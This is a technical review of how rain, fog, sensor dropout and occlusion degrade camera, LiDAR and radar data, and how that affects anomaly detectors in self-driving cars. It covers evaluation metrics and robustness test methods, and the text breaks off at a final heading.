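# Robustness of self-driving anomaly detectors to rain, sensor dropout and occlusion

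## What an anomaly detector in a self-driving car does

An anomaly detector is a program that scores how far its input departs from normal data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Self-driving cars need one because the software that interprets their sensors learns from examples, and no collection of examples covers everything that turns up on a road. The input comes mostly from cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Rain, lost readings and mud on the lens degrade the data from both sensors, and the detector has to work from that degraded data. Much of the research appears under the name "out-of-distribution detection", where the distribution is that of the training data.

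### Why perception needs a separate check

A typical camera system assigns each pixel to one class from a fixed list. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images, has 19 such classes. The network's last step turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one across the list, and the list has no entry for "none of these". The network therefore has to label a sofa on the road as something like road, car or wall, and it often does so with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) treats the lack of an explicit mechanism for identifying unknown input as the basic limitation of such models.

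An anomaly detector models what is normal. For example, SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct camera images from ordinary driving. The reconstructed image differs a little from the original even on familiar roads, and it should differ more on unfamiliar ones. SelfOracle uses the size of this difference as its anomaly score.

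*Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) explains how to set the alarm threshold from the scores of normal driving. Developers fit a probability distribution to those scores and set the threshold so that only a small fraction ε of normal scores should exceed it. With ε = 0.05, about 5% of normal cases should trigger an alarm. In SelfOracle's simulator tests, two versions raised alarms in 11% and 10% of normal cases and predicted 77% and 72% of failures, respectively. The false alarm rates may have exceeded 5% because the test tracks contained steadily growing disturbances. Keeping a threshold valid as conditions change is a separate problem.

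### Unfamiliar things and unfamiliar conditions

A semantic anomaly is something of a kind absent from the training data, such as a sofa in the road. A condition shift is a change in how familiar things look to the sensor, such as when a network trained only on daytime images is given images of the same street at night. Papers usually call this covariate shift or domain shift.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, stays the same. For example, dark images become far more common than they were in training, but a pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. The causes listed in the paper include heavier rain or fog than the designers planned for and hardware faults, such as a camera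 that produces blurred images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also lists weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as causes.

Nothing keeps the two apart on a real road, where the sofa may well lie in the rain.

### Four families of detector

**Pixel-level detectors** look for unknown objects. They take a camera image and return a map with one anomaly score per pixel, which papers print as a heatmap. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses red for high scores and blue for low ones. An early method uses the segmentation network's own uncertainty, so a pixel's anomaly score rises as its highest class probability falls. This works badly because the network is often confident and wrong. Shoeb and colleagues compare methods by average precision (defined below; the maximum is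 100%) on a benchmark of 327 road images with 388 unknown objects. The early method gets 16%. RbA, short for "rejected by all", gives a pixel a high score when it fits none of the known classes. It gets 95% with outlier exposure and 88% without. In outlier exposure, developers show the network stand-ins for unknown objects during training, often objects cut from other image collections and pasted into street scenes. A car can treat a high-scoring patch in its lane as an obstacle and brake or steer around it, but little research has studied this step, and an animal calls for a different response than lost cargo.

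**Input-novelty monitors** give the whole image or scan a single score. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) pass every training image through a large pre-trained vision network to get a feature vector. Their simplest monitor averages these vectors into f̄ and compares a new image's vector f with it by cosine similarity, f·f̄ / (‖f‖‖f̄‖). A value near 1 means the new image is similar to the training average. More elaborate versions fit a probability density to the training vectors and use the density at the new vector as the score. None of these monitors locates the anomaly, so the car can't use the alarm to steer around it. The alarm can still prompt a human to take over or start a safe fallback, two of the responses that Hodge and colleagues list. Keser and colleagues also tried discarding the least familiar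 images before segmentation, and segmentation of the remaining images improved as the filter became stricter.

**Detectors of abnormal driving** look for unusual movement. Early ones set fixed limits on the car's own signals, such as speed, brake pedal position, acceleration and steering. According to *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025), such limits can understate the risk in complicated traffic and overstate it when the driver has the car under control. Learned detectors read video or the paths of nearby vehicles. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains separate modules on normal driving for the whole scene, the relative motion of two road users, and the path of each one. A Kalman filter, a standard way of combining noisy measurements over time, merges their outputs into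 one score per time step. Separate modules are useful because in a slow sideways collision each car's own path can look smooth, and only their relative motion is odd. The paper suggests feeding the score to the motion planner. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) uses vehicle paths instead, and one of its cases is an abrupt lane change across the path of the car behind, with almost no change in speed. Its method also caught a case missed by a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

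**Degradation detectors** instead detect when a sensor is losing its ability to perceive its surroundings. Bogdoll and colleagues describe one that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. Rain makes LiDAR scans sparser and noisier and lowers their average intensity. Zhang's team flattened each scan into an image of intensities and trained a network to place dry scans inside a sphere in its internal space and rainy ones away from the centre. A scan's distance from the centre is its score. On simulated drives, the score rose with rainfall, with a rank correlation of up to 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Because the alarm indicates a problem with the sensor rather than something on the road, the sensible responses are to slow down, give another sensor more weight, or stop.

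### What researchers have covered

The 2022 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues is still a useful overview of the methods. Its tables sort fifty entries by sensor and by what the anomaly score is based on: the network's confidence, the error in reconstructing the input, a generative model, extracted features, or the error in predicting what comes next. The survey also orders anomalies by how hard they are to detect, from domain changes through single objects and whole scenes to scenarios that unfold over time. Half the entries use cameras, and four use LiDAR alone. Bogdoll's 2025 dissertation, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, reworks the survey and lists 24 camera methods and the same four LiDAR-only methods. Both works leave out sensor failures, so neither is much help in understanding how a blocked camera affects a detector.

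Most benchmarks likewise contain only camera images. According to *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), those built from sequences mostly cover strange objects and neglect strange driving. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception. It uses a driving simulator to produce matching camera and LiDAR data with 178 kinds of misplaced object, including an ape and an old television, and one kind of abnormal driving, in which a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To compare detectors across sensors, it maps every score onto a common grid of half-metre cubes.

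Researchers have not settled whether bad weather counts as an anomaly. Unlike most benchmarks, AnoVox explicitly defines normality as whatever the training data contain. Those data include heavy rain, so rain is normal in AnoVox, whereas Keser and colleagues count fog among the things a monitor should flag.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 camera frames, 50 of which contain an anomaly, and that it uses only four different scores. (The numbers are invented.)

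| Anomaly score | Frames with an anomaly | Normal frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 750 |

An alarm threshold of 0.5 gives this confusion table:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Normal | 40 false positives (FP) | 910 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics are calculated from the two tables. P is precision, R is recall, and k indexes the thresholds from the highest score to the lowest.

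| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/80 = 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 80/130 = 0.62 |
| MCC | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 36,000/59,127 = 0.61 |
| AUROC | Probability(anomaly scores above normal) + ½ · probability(tie) | 0.95 |
| AP | Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ | 0.58 |
| FPR95 | FP / (FP + TN) at the highest threshold with recall ≥ 0.95 | 200/950 = 0.21 |

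Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalies that trigger an alarm. F1 combines the two and ignores true negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a detector that performs at chance.

These four measures depend on the threshold, and the other three describe the scores themselves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, and guessing gives 0.5. Average precision (AP), which some papers call AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. FPR95 is the share of normal cases flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalies.

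Half of this detector's alarms are false at the chosen threshold, despite its high AUROC of 0.95. FPR95 is closer to what a passenger would notice. To catch 48 of the 50 anomalies, the detector raises 200 false alarms. FPR95 is also close to the kind of requirement Hodge and colleagues recommend to safety engineers, which states a false positive rate at a given true positive rate.

A method can have a good AP and a poor FPR95. On the LostAndFound benchmark of road obstacles, one method in the tables of Shoeb and colleagues has the second-best AP, 84%, but an FPR95 of 100%, meaning it would have to flag every normal pixel to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. The method relies on a model that outlines only the objects it is prompted for, so the likely cause is that some objects never got a prompt and score no higher than the background.

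Definitions of FPR95 also vary. Keser and colleagues treat normal images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of anomalies the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of normal images. In the example above, the nearest available threshold gives 10/50, or 0.20. This is close to 0.21, but it measures missed anomalies, not false alarms.

AP values from datasets with different shares of anomalies are not directly comparable. If a detector assigns scores at random, the cases it flags at any threshold contain the same share of anomalies as the whole dataset. Its precision therefore equals that share at every level of recall, and so does its AP, the area under the precision-recall curve. In the example, chance-level AP is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If normal frames were ten times as common and the detector were unchanged, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, but AP would fall from 0.58 to 0.16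 because there would be ten times as many false alarms for the same number of true ones.

RbA without outlier exposure had an AP of 88% on the road-obstacle benchmark but gets 0.7% on AnoVox. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues warn against comparing such figures, since AnoVox's grid of cubes makes anomalies much rarer relative to normal data. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because RbA's AUROC on AnoVox is 57%, not far above guessing, and a LiDAR detector called REAL gets 43%, which is worse than guessing. In one scene, REAL gave a cow the same uncertainty as the ground, and the accompanying classifier labelled most of the cow a car.

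### The detector reads the same data

An anomaly detector needs usable sensor data, but it reads the same degraded images and scans as the system it checks. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the perception model, which they call filters, from separate programs around it, which they call wrappers. A filter takes little compute, but its performance depends heavily on the model's. A wrapper is more independent of the model, but if it reads the same camera, it still depends on that camera. If a water drop on the lens covers a cardboard box, no detector using that camera gets any pixels of the box to score.

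Rain has a less clear-cut effect than a covered lens. It can make the whole image unlike the training data, which raises scores everywhere and sets off the alarm on an empty road. It can also blur a box on the road into the asphalt until the two score alike and no alarm sounds. A detector's ability to find anomalies in bad conditions is therefore separate from its ability to detect that conditions are bad. For example, an input-novelty monitor that flags every wet frame detects the rain but gives no information about the box, while a pixel-level detector trained on wet roads may find the box without indicating that the camera's range has halved.

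## How rain, dropout and occlusion change sensor data

Whether rain sets off false alarms or hides a real object depends on how the sensor forms each reading and how the software stores it.

### LiDAR in rain and fog

Even in clear air, the echo of a LiDAR pulse weakens with the square of the distance. Rain weakens it further because drops scatter and absorb some of the light. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, describe a program that adds simulated weather to recorded scans. Their equation for the power received from an object, in arbitrary units, is

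P(R) = ρ · exp(−2αR) / R²

R is the distance in metres, ρ is the object's reflectivity, and α is the attenuation coefficient, or how much the air dims the beam per metre. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the rain twice, out and back. The simulated sensor reports a point only if the power exceeds a minimum, which LISA derives from the maximum range on the manufacturer's data sheet.

Kilic and colleagues check their values of α against the formula 1.45 · r^0.64 decibels per kilometre, where r is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. The formula comes within 25% of measurements in real rain. At 25 mm/h, it gives 11.4 dB/km, or α = 0.0026 per metre. For an object 100 m away, exp(−2 × 0.0026 × 100) = 0.59, so the echo keeps 59% of its clear-air power. If α were 25% higher, the echo would keep 52%, and if it were 25% lower, 68%.

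Rain of this strength weakens the echo from an object at 100 m about as much as moving the object to 130 m in dry weather would. It therefore mainly removes objects whose echoes were already weak. A white van at 100 m stays in the scan, but a dark tyre on the road may disappear.

Fog can be far worse than rain. In heavy fog on a test track, *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) measured an α of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, about eighty times the value in the example, and estimated that the LiDAR could detect objects only out to 17–19 m. A cubic metre of fog holds about a thousand times as many droplets as a cubic metre of rain, according to *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect on the Performance* (Haider, Pigniczki et al., 2023).

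Real sensors can lose more in rain than the equation predicts. For *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) pointed three LiDARs at boards 50, 58 and 66 m away and recorded data for six months. All three began to lose points on the boards at around 10 mm/h. The Velodyne sensor lost every board at about 50 mm/h, although the equation predicts that about two-thirds of the power remains at 50 m in such rain. The other two sensors lost only the farthest board, at around 70 mm/h. The researchers attribute the differences between sensors mostly to signal processing, which manufacturers don't disclose. Water on the sensor covers may have added to the loss, although a small roof kept most of it off.

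Drops also send back echoes. LISA places random drops in each beam and compares their echoes with the object's. If a drop's echo is stronger, the simulated sensor reports the distance to the drop, so one drop can add a false point near the car and delete a real point farther away. Nearby drops are more likely to produce the stronger echo because their echoes travel a shorter distance.

Linnhoff and colleagues counted the false points caused by rain in beams aimed above the horizon, where a LiDAR records nothing in dry weather. In 59 mm/h rain, a Blickfeld sensor produced more than 0.2 false points per beam. A Velodyne sensor's median count never rose above about 0.0015 per beam, although single scans reached 0.06. The false points were close to the sensor, with 95% lying within 14 m for the Blickfeld and 18 m for the Velodyne.

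Raindrops can degrade the sensor's data even when their echoes are too weak to register as points. Haider and colleagues explain that light scattered back by the drops raises the background noise in the receiver, which can hide a dark object close to the car.

The pattern of false points also depends on the laser's wavelength. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compares two LiDAR models on trucks driven on public roads. In heavy rain, the model with a 905-nanometre laser produced scattered false points from drops and wheel spray. The 1,550-nanometre model returned fewer and dimmer points overall, but also produced dense clusters of false points near the truck. The clusters are more dangerous because the perception software could mistake one for an obstacle and brake.

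Rain doesn't always reduce the number of LiDAR points on an object. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) observed fixed targets at a British weather station for two years. During one downpour, the brightness of a LiDAR target fell while the number of points on it rose. They suspect that the wet surface scattered more light back at low intensity, and warn that other targets may behave differently.

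On an empty road, dim echoes and floating points tend to raise the anomaly score if the training scans were recorded in dry weather. The size of the increase depends on what the score measures. The LiDAR study on trucks used a score based on how tightly neighbouring points cluster. That score alone detected rain in the 905-nanometre data, but the other sensor's false points were clustered, so detecting rain there required an added intensity term. A real anomaly tends to score lower as it loses points, and a dark or distant one may return no points to score.

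### Rain, fog and glare in camera images

**Streaks** come from drops that fall while the shutter is open. A drop 2 mm wide falls at about 6 m/s, according to the formula Haider and colleagues use. In a 10-millisecond exposure it travels 6 cm, so the camera records a line instead of a dot. The streaks change from frame to frame, which makes them easier to filter out than water on the glass.

**Drops on the lens**, or on the window in front of it, bend light from a wide area and can stay in place for many frames. They can matter more than the rain in the air. Smith and colleagues measured how much fine detail a camera preserved on a day with a cloudburst of more than 100 mm/h and a later spell of light rain below 7 mm/h. The image stayed sharp for the first half hour of the light rain, until drops formed on the window. At times it then became more blurred than in the heavier rain, so the rain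 rate alone would be a poor guide to this camera's image quality. They left out images in which drops hid the test target, so their figures understate the effect of the drops.

**Lower contrast** comes from fog, spray and dense rain between the camera and the scene. Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, give the standard equation for it, which in simplified form is

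I = J · exp(−βd) + A · (1 − exp(−βd))

J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance to the object and β is the attenuation coefficient for visible light. As d increases, the pixel's brightness changes from J towards A.

Suppose a box lies on the road 100 m ahead in fog with a visibility of 200 m. The usual approximation for the attenuation coefficient, β = 3 / visibility, gives 0.015 per metre, so exp(−0.015 × 100), or 22%, of the light from the box and the road beside it reaches the camera. The haze adds the same amount of light to both, so 22% of the difference between them remains. If the box was 60 brightness levels darker than the asphalt in clear air, it is about 13 levels darker in the fog. Spray behind a lorry has a similar effect, but only in one moving patch of the image.

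**Wet roads** reflect headlights, traffic lights and other vehicles. Li and colleagues drove a test car through artificial rain and compared its camera system's estimates of other vehicles' sideways positions with a more accurate reference. The average error was 2 cm on a dry road, 11 cm on a wet road without rain, and 3 cm in heavy rain. They blame the 11 cm error on reflections and glare. But the errors varied most in heavy rain, and the wipers were running, so the test doesn't show that falling rain is harmless.

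**Glare** can drive pixels to their maximum value, erasing any detail there. Sunlight can also affect LiDAR. At sunrise, two of the three LiDAR sensors that Linnhoff and colleagues tested returned false points in the direction of the sun, at distances across their whole range, while the third returned none.

Wipers clear the glass but briefly block the camera's view. *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022) reports a test by the American Automobile Association in which engineers sprayed water at the windscreen in front of driver-assistance cameras. The cars hit a stationary dummy vehicle in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and none warned that its system was working less well. These were ordinary production cars, but a degradation detector should prevent the same failure to warn.

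Streaks, drops and reflections add patterns that are absent from a dry-weather detector's training data, so they tend to raise anomaly scores on normal roads. A red light reflected in a puddle can look like an unknown object. Haze can raise the score of the whole image while lowering the score of a box on the road. A thick drop or saturated patch over the box hides it completely.

### How radar differs

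Car radar uses radio waves about 4 mm long. These waves pass through fog and light rain with little scattering because the droplets are smaller than the wavelength, according to Srivastav and Mandal (2023) in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*. Large raindrops, which can reach 6 mm according to *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*, scatter the waves more.

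Smith and colleagues found that the echo from a radar target 175 m away weakened by roughly 0.16 dB for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. At 25 mm/h the loss is about 4 dB, the same as the LiDAR formula predicts over that distance. In the cloudburst, which included some hail, the radar echo fell by 20 dB, to a hundredth of its normal power. The comparison uses only one day's rain, and water on the radar and its target probably added to the loss. Still, it fits the calculations of Srivastav and Mandal, in which attenuation in the air is modest for both sensors even in heavy rain; radar's clearest advantage over LiDAR is in fog.

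Radar captures less detail than LiDAR. In Li and colleagues' test, radar misplaced other vehicles sideways by an average of 45 cm in dry weather, compared with 1.5 cm for LiDAR. Heavy rain increased these errors to 51 cm and 7 cm. A radar-based anomaly score should therefore change less in rain than a LiDAR-based one. However, radar waves also bounce off nearby surfaces and create ghost objects, even in good weather, which can raise the score on a normal road. Because radar detail is coarse, a small box may not stand out even in dry weather.

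Sensor data can also stay degraded after heavy rain ends. In the British trial, all three sensor types took time to recover, probably because windows and targets were still wet. An anomaly detector that raises an alarm shortly after the rain may therefore be correct.

### Dropout and the code for a missing reading

**Randomly missing points** affect small objects most. If 40% of LiDAR points vanish independently, an object with 20 points keeps 12 on average, but an object with two points disappears completely in 16% of scans.

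**A dead sensor**, or a dead part of one, leaves a regular gap in the data. A spinning LiDAR has a stack of lasers, each scanning at a different vertical angle. *S-RAF* (Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues, 2024) simulates a failed laser in a driving simulator by deleting all the points from its channel. The remaining lasers can miss a low object at some distances. For a faulty camera, *S-RAF* turns random pixels black or white. If a whole camera fails and produces only black frames, an input-novelty monitor trained on daylight should detect the failure immediately.

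A frozen frame is hard to detect because the camera keeps delivering the last good image, which looks normal. SelfOracle, which scores each image by how badly a network reconstructs it, would give an old image of an ordinary road the same low score every time. Detecting the fault requires comparing frames with each other or with the car's speed. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m during a half-second freeze.

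**Late data** are correct but out of date. If the car is moving at 30 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay puts a stationary object's recorded position, relative to the car, off by 3 m. A detector that combines a late LiDAR scan with a current camera image may register one object in two places or flag a mismatch between the sensors.

Hardware faults can also add readings. In the LiDAR study on trucks, a sensor with defective shielding filled its scan with false points for about ten seconds as it passed a mobile phone mast.

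When a reading is missing, the software still has to put something in its place. Suppose four neighbouring beams hit a flat board 40 m away, and one echo gets lost. (The numbers are invented, and the sensor's maximum range is 200 m.)

| Code for the lost reading | Stored distances (m) | Mean (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40, 40, 0, 40 | 30 | 17 |
| Maximum range | 40, 40, 200, 40 | 80 | 69 |
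| Marked as missing and left out | 40, 40, –, 40 | 40 | 0 |

LISA records each lost point as a distance of zero and labels it as lost. When it converts distances and angles to positions, it places all these points at the sensor's location. Software that ignores the label would find a cluster of points there, as if an object were touching the sensor, and the cluster would grow as the rain got heavier. The scoring method in *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* also stores missing readings as zero but excludes them before calculating anything.

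A maximum-range reading means the opposite, that the beam hit nothing and the road is clear. Recording a lost echo this way is the more dangerous mistake in rain, because the lost echoes come disproportionately from dark and distant objects. Smith and colleagues warn about the same error in cameras: if heavy rain cuts a camera's range from 100 m to 20 m, the car must not treat the space beyond 20 m as empty.

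A learned detector may get used to missing lidar returns, whether they are recorded as zeros or explicitly marked "missing". Beams aimed at the sky never return, so zeros are normal in the upper part of every training scan, and the detector may react only to zeros lower down. Even an explicit "missing" mark is the same whether the beam went into open sky, hit a black tyre or came from a broken laser.

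If a detector treats the values that fill in for missing readings as real measurements, zeros tend to raise anomaly scores on normal roads, and maximum-range values tend to lower them on real anomalies. Leaving the missing readings out avoids both errors, but the detector can't score an object if all the beams that hit it are missing. Frozen frames can keep the score low however much the road ahead has changed.

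### Sensor occlusion and scene occlusion

In sensor occlusion, something such as mud, snow or a leaf blocks the sensor itself. Omeiza and colleagues model this by multiplying the image by a mask:

I_occluded(x, y) = I(x, y) · (1 − M(x, y))

M is 1 where dirt blocks the pixel at (x, y) and 0 where the view is clear. Values in between can represent a thin film of dirt. Some programs reverse the mask, using 1 for a clear pixel, and multiply by M directly.

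A detector that scores one image at a time cannot recover what lies behind an opaque patch. Take two images of the same street that are identical except that one has a box on the road. If the same patch covers the whole box in one image and the same area in the other, the two images become identical. The detector must then give both the same score, however well it was trained. Earlier frames or another sensor might still show the box.

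The model crudely turns blocked pixels black. Real mud has a colour and a blurred edge, and a water drop bends light instead of stopping it, so a detector that handles black rectangles may still fail on dirt. Omeiza and colleagues use the same formula for LiDAR, where the coding problem recurs because multiplying a distance by zero gives zero, which is also the code for an object touching the sensor.

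In scene occlusion, the sensor works properly but another object blocks its view, as when a parked van hides a child. Mud on the lens can look similar in a single frame, since it also leaves a region without information about the road. The difference shows over several frames, because mud stays on the same pixels while the area hidden by the van shifts as the car approaches.

A patch of mud hides any anomaly behind it and usually raises the anomaly score of a normal image, because it is unlike anything in clean training data. A parked van also hides anomalies, but the image is sharp and the van is familiar, so the score stays low and there is nothing for an anomaly detector or a degradation detector to flag. Radar can sometimes help, since Srivastav and Mandal note that it can detect hidden road users before a camera or LiDAR does. Otherwise the car has to slow down until its view changes.

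## How robustness to degraded sensing is tested

A testable claim of robustness names the detector, the disturbance, the range of severity, the metric and the loss that the developers will tolerate. "Robust to rain" is too vague to test. A testable version might say that, when a given detector's alarm threshold is fixed in dry weather, its miss rate for boxes on the road rises by at most 5 percentage points in rain of up to 25 mm/h, and it raises at most one extra false alarm per hour. A test could disprove this claim, but a pass would not show how the detector performs in rain of 50 mm/h or in fog.

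Most of the studies in this section test semantic segmentation networks, detectors of familiar objects, or driving software rather than anomaly detectors. Most of their lessons about test design still apply to anomaly detectors, because all these systems read the same degraded data, but their scores do not transfer.

### Three sources of degraded data

The easiest method is to corrupt a clean recording with a program. LISA adds rain to LiDAR scans, and image filters add blur, noise or black patches. The tester has the same scene with and without the damage, so any change in a detector's score comes from the damage. But the program includes only the effects its developers thought of. Fog, for instance, hides distant objects more than near ones, and an image filter without distance data can't reproduce that.

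A driving simulator renders the whole scene, including the weather. The simulated car can react to what it detects, so testers can count crashes as well as mislabelled pixels, and they can put a sofa on the road without endangering anyone. However, the weather is only as realistic as the rendering. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, warn that CARLA, the simulator they used, simplifies weather effects and keeps camera images fairly sharp at speeds where a real camera's would blur.

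Recordings from real bad weather have the right physics, but the effect of the weather is hard to isolate because the street, the traffic and the light change too. They are also scarce. One set of real fog images listed in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) has only 101 pictures. The shortage is worse for anomaly detectors, because each test picture must show an unusual object in bad weather. *ClimaOoD* (2025) uses generated pictures instead, and all four pixel-level detectors in its test lost some accuracy in bad conditions.

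### Component failures and driving failures

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared an unusually wide range of artificial image corruptions, which they call perturbations. They ranked the 2,943 papers from their literature search by citations and date, then read down the list until ten in a row added nothing new. They found 38 types of perturbation in 20 sources and kept 32. They dropped five that don't produce valid driving images, such as rotation, which can turn the road upside down. They also dropped zoom blur, because it took 96 milliseconds per frame and the faster simulator's limit was 33.

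The researchers increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that point, and divided the range into five equally spaced intensity levels. Level 3 fog is therefore not defined by a visibility in metres, and nobody can say how often a car would encounter it.

The study covers two driver-assistance systems. The SegFormer network assigns a class to every pixel. Its score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes. DAVE-2 steers and controls speed directly from the camera image. Its score is the share of drives it completes on ten roads in each of two simulators. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the five intensities.

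| Perturbation | Segmentation IoU | Drives completed, Udacity simulator | Drives completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Cutout (black rectangles) | 0.64 | 84% | 66% |

Snow barely affected the segmentation, but it made the car leave the road in 35 of 50 drives in the Udacity simulator. Impulse noise ruined the segmentation but hardly affected the driving. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks use different networks and different images. Still, the segmentation scores would have been a very poor predictor of the driving failures. An anomaly detector's AP may be just as poor a predictor of whether the car avoids an obstacle.

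The two simulators also give different results, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to how each models the car's movement. The averages obscure wide variation. In fog, the IoU ranged from 0.67 at one intensity to 0.29 at another, so the average of 0.56 describes neither light fog nor dense fog.

S-RAF, the framework Omeiza and colleagues built on CARLA, applies whole-system testing to broken and dirty sensors. A driving program completes a route normally and then repeats it under each kind of disturbance. Its driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, reduced for every collision or traffic offence. For each disturbance j, the framework calculates a robustness ratio:

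sⱼ = lowest driving score under disturbance j / driving score without any disturbance

Taking the lowest score is sensible, because a program that handles drizzle but crashes in a downpour could still have a good average. Interfuser, the best of the three learned programs in the test, had a normal driving score of 54.4. Its ratio was 0.93 with dirt on a camera, 0.80 with dead LiDAR channels, 0.29 with dirt on the LiDAR and 0.24 in bad weather. These figures come from a single route, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a measurement of Interfuser's robustness.

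A weak program can also have a high ratio. LBC, an older program, kept 99.9% of its score with a faulty speedometer, but that score was only 12.5, and it completed 28% of the route on average. Interfuser kept only 29% of its score of 54.4 with a dirty LiDAR, but the resulting 15.8 was still higher than LBC's score with everything working. Omeiza and colleagues warn against trusting LBC's ratios. Similarly, an anomaly detector with an AUROC of 0.57 on dry roads and 0.55 in rain would keep 96% of its score despite being close to useless in both conditions.

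### Object detectors in real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from a dataset called BDD100K. They then tested them on ACDC, a separate collection of real images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their metric, mAP50, is the AP averaged over four classes (car, bus, truck and person), where a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. They define the loss as

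Drop = max(0, (mAP50 in clear weather − mAP50 in bad weather) / mAP50 in clear weather) × 100%

| Condition | Drop across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Night | 50.4–62.9% |
| Rain | 19.2–35.4% |
| Snow | 16.1–24.4% |
| Fog | 0–3.0% |

One of the detectors, YOLO11m, scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682). Fog is unlikely to help a camera, so the fog images probably show easier scenes. The reported drop doesn't reveal this because the formula records every improvement as a drop of zero. The other rows are also doubtful, since the clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets. A drop of 30% in rain therefore combines the effect of rain with the effects of different streets and cameras.

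The night figures depend heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. Each class has equal weight in the average, but the night images contain 2,000 cars, 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's overall drop of 53.6% combines drops of 22% for cars, 35% for people, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. Anomaly tests are prone to the same problem because they often have only a handful of examples of each unusual object.

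A single accuracy figure also mixes missed objects with false detections. For cars, the AP of the Faster R-CNN detector was 25% lower at night than in clear weather. Its recall fell from 81% to 69%, so it missed nearly a third of the cars instead of a fifth. Its precision fell from 48% to 18%, mostly because the night images contain about four cars each and the clear images about eleven, and precision falls when there are fewer real objects to find. Calculated from the published figures, false car boxes rose by a third, from 9.6 per clear image to 12.8 per night image. Tests of anomaly detectors should likewise count false alarms per image or per hour.

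Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the share of accuracy they keep, averaged over the four conditions. Faster R-CNN comes first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%. YOLO11m is still the more accurate of the two in bad weather, with an average mAP50 of 0.51 against 0.45, and it ranks lower only because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

Some anomaly detectors use the network's own confidence as their score, so it matters whether that confidence still matches accuracy in bad weather. The study measures the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are correct. The gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition for the three YOLO detectors, while for DETR it grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The low YOLO figures are only partly reassuring because the measure covers only the boxes a detector draws and leaves out objects it misses,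 such as a pedestrian in the dark.

### A stop sign and a pass mark

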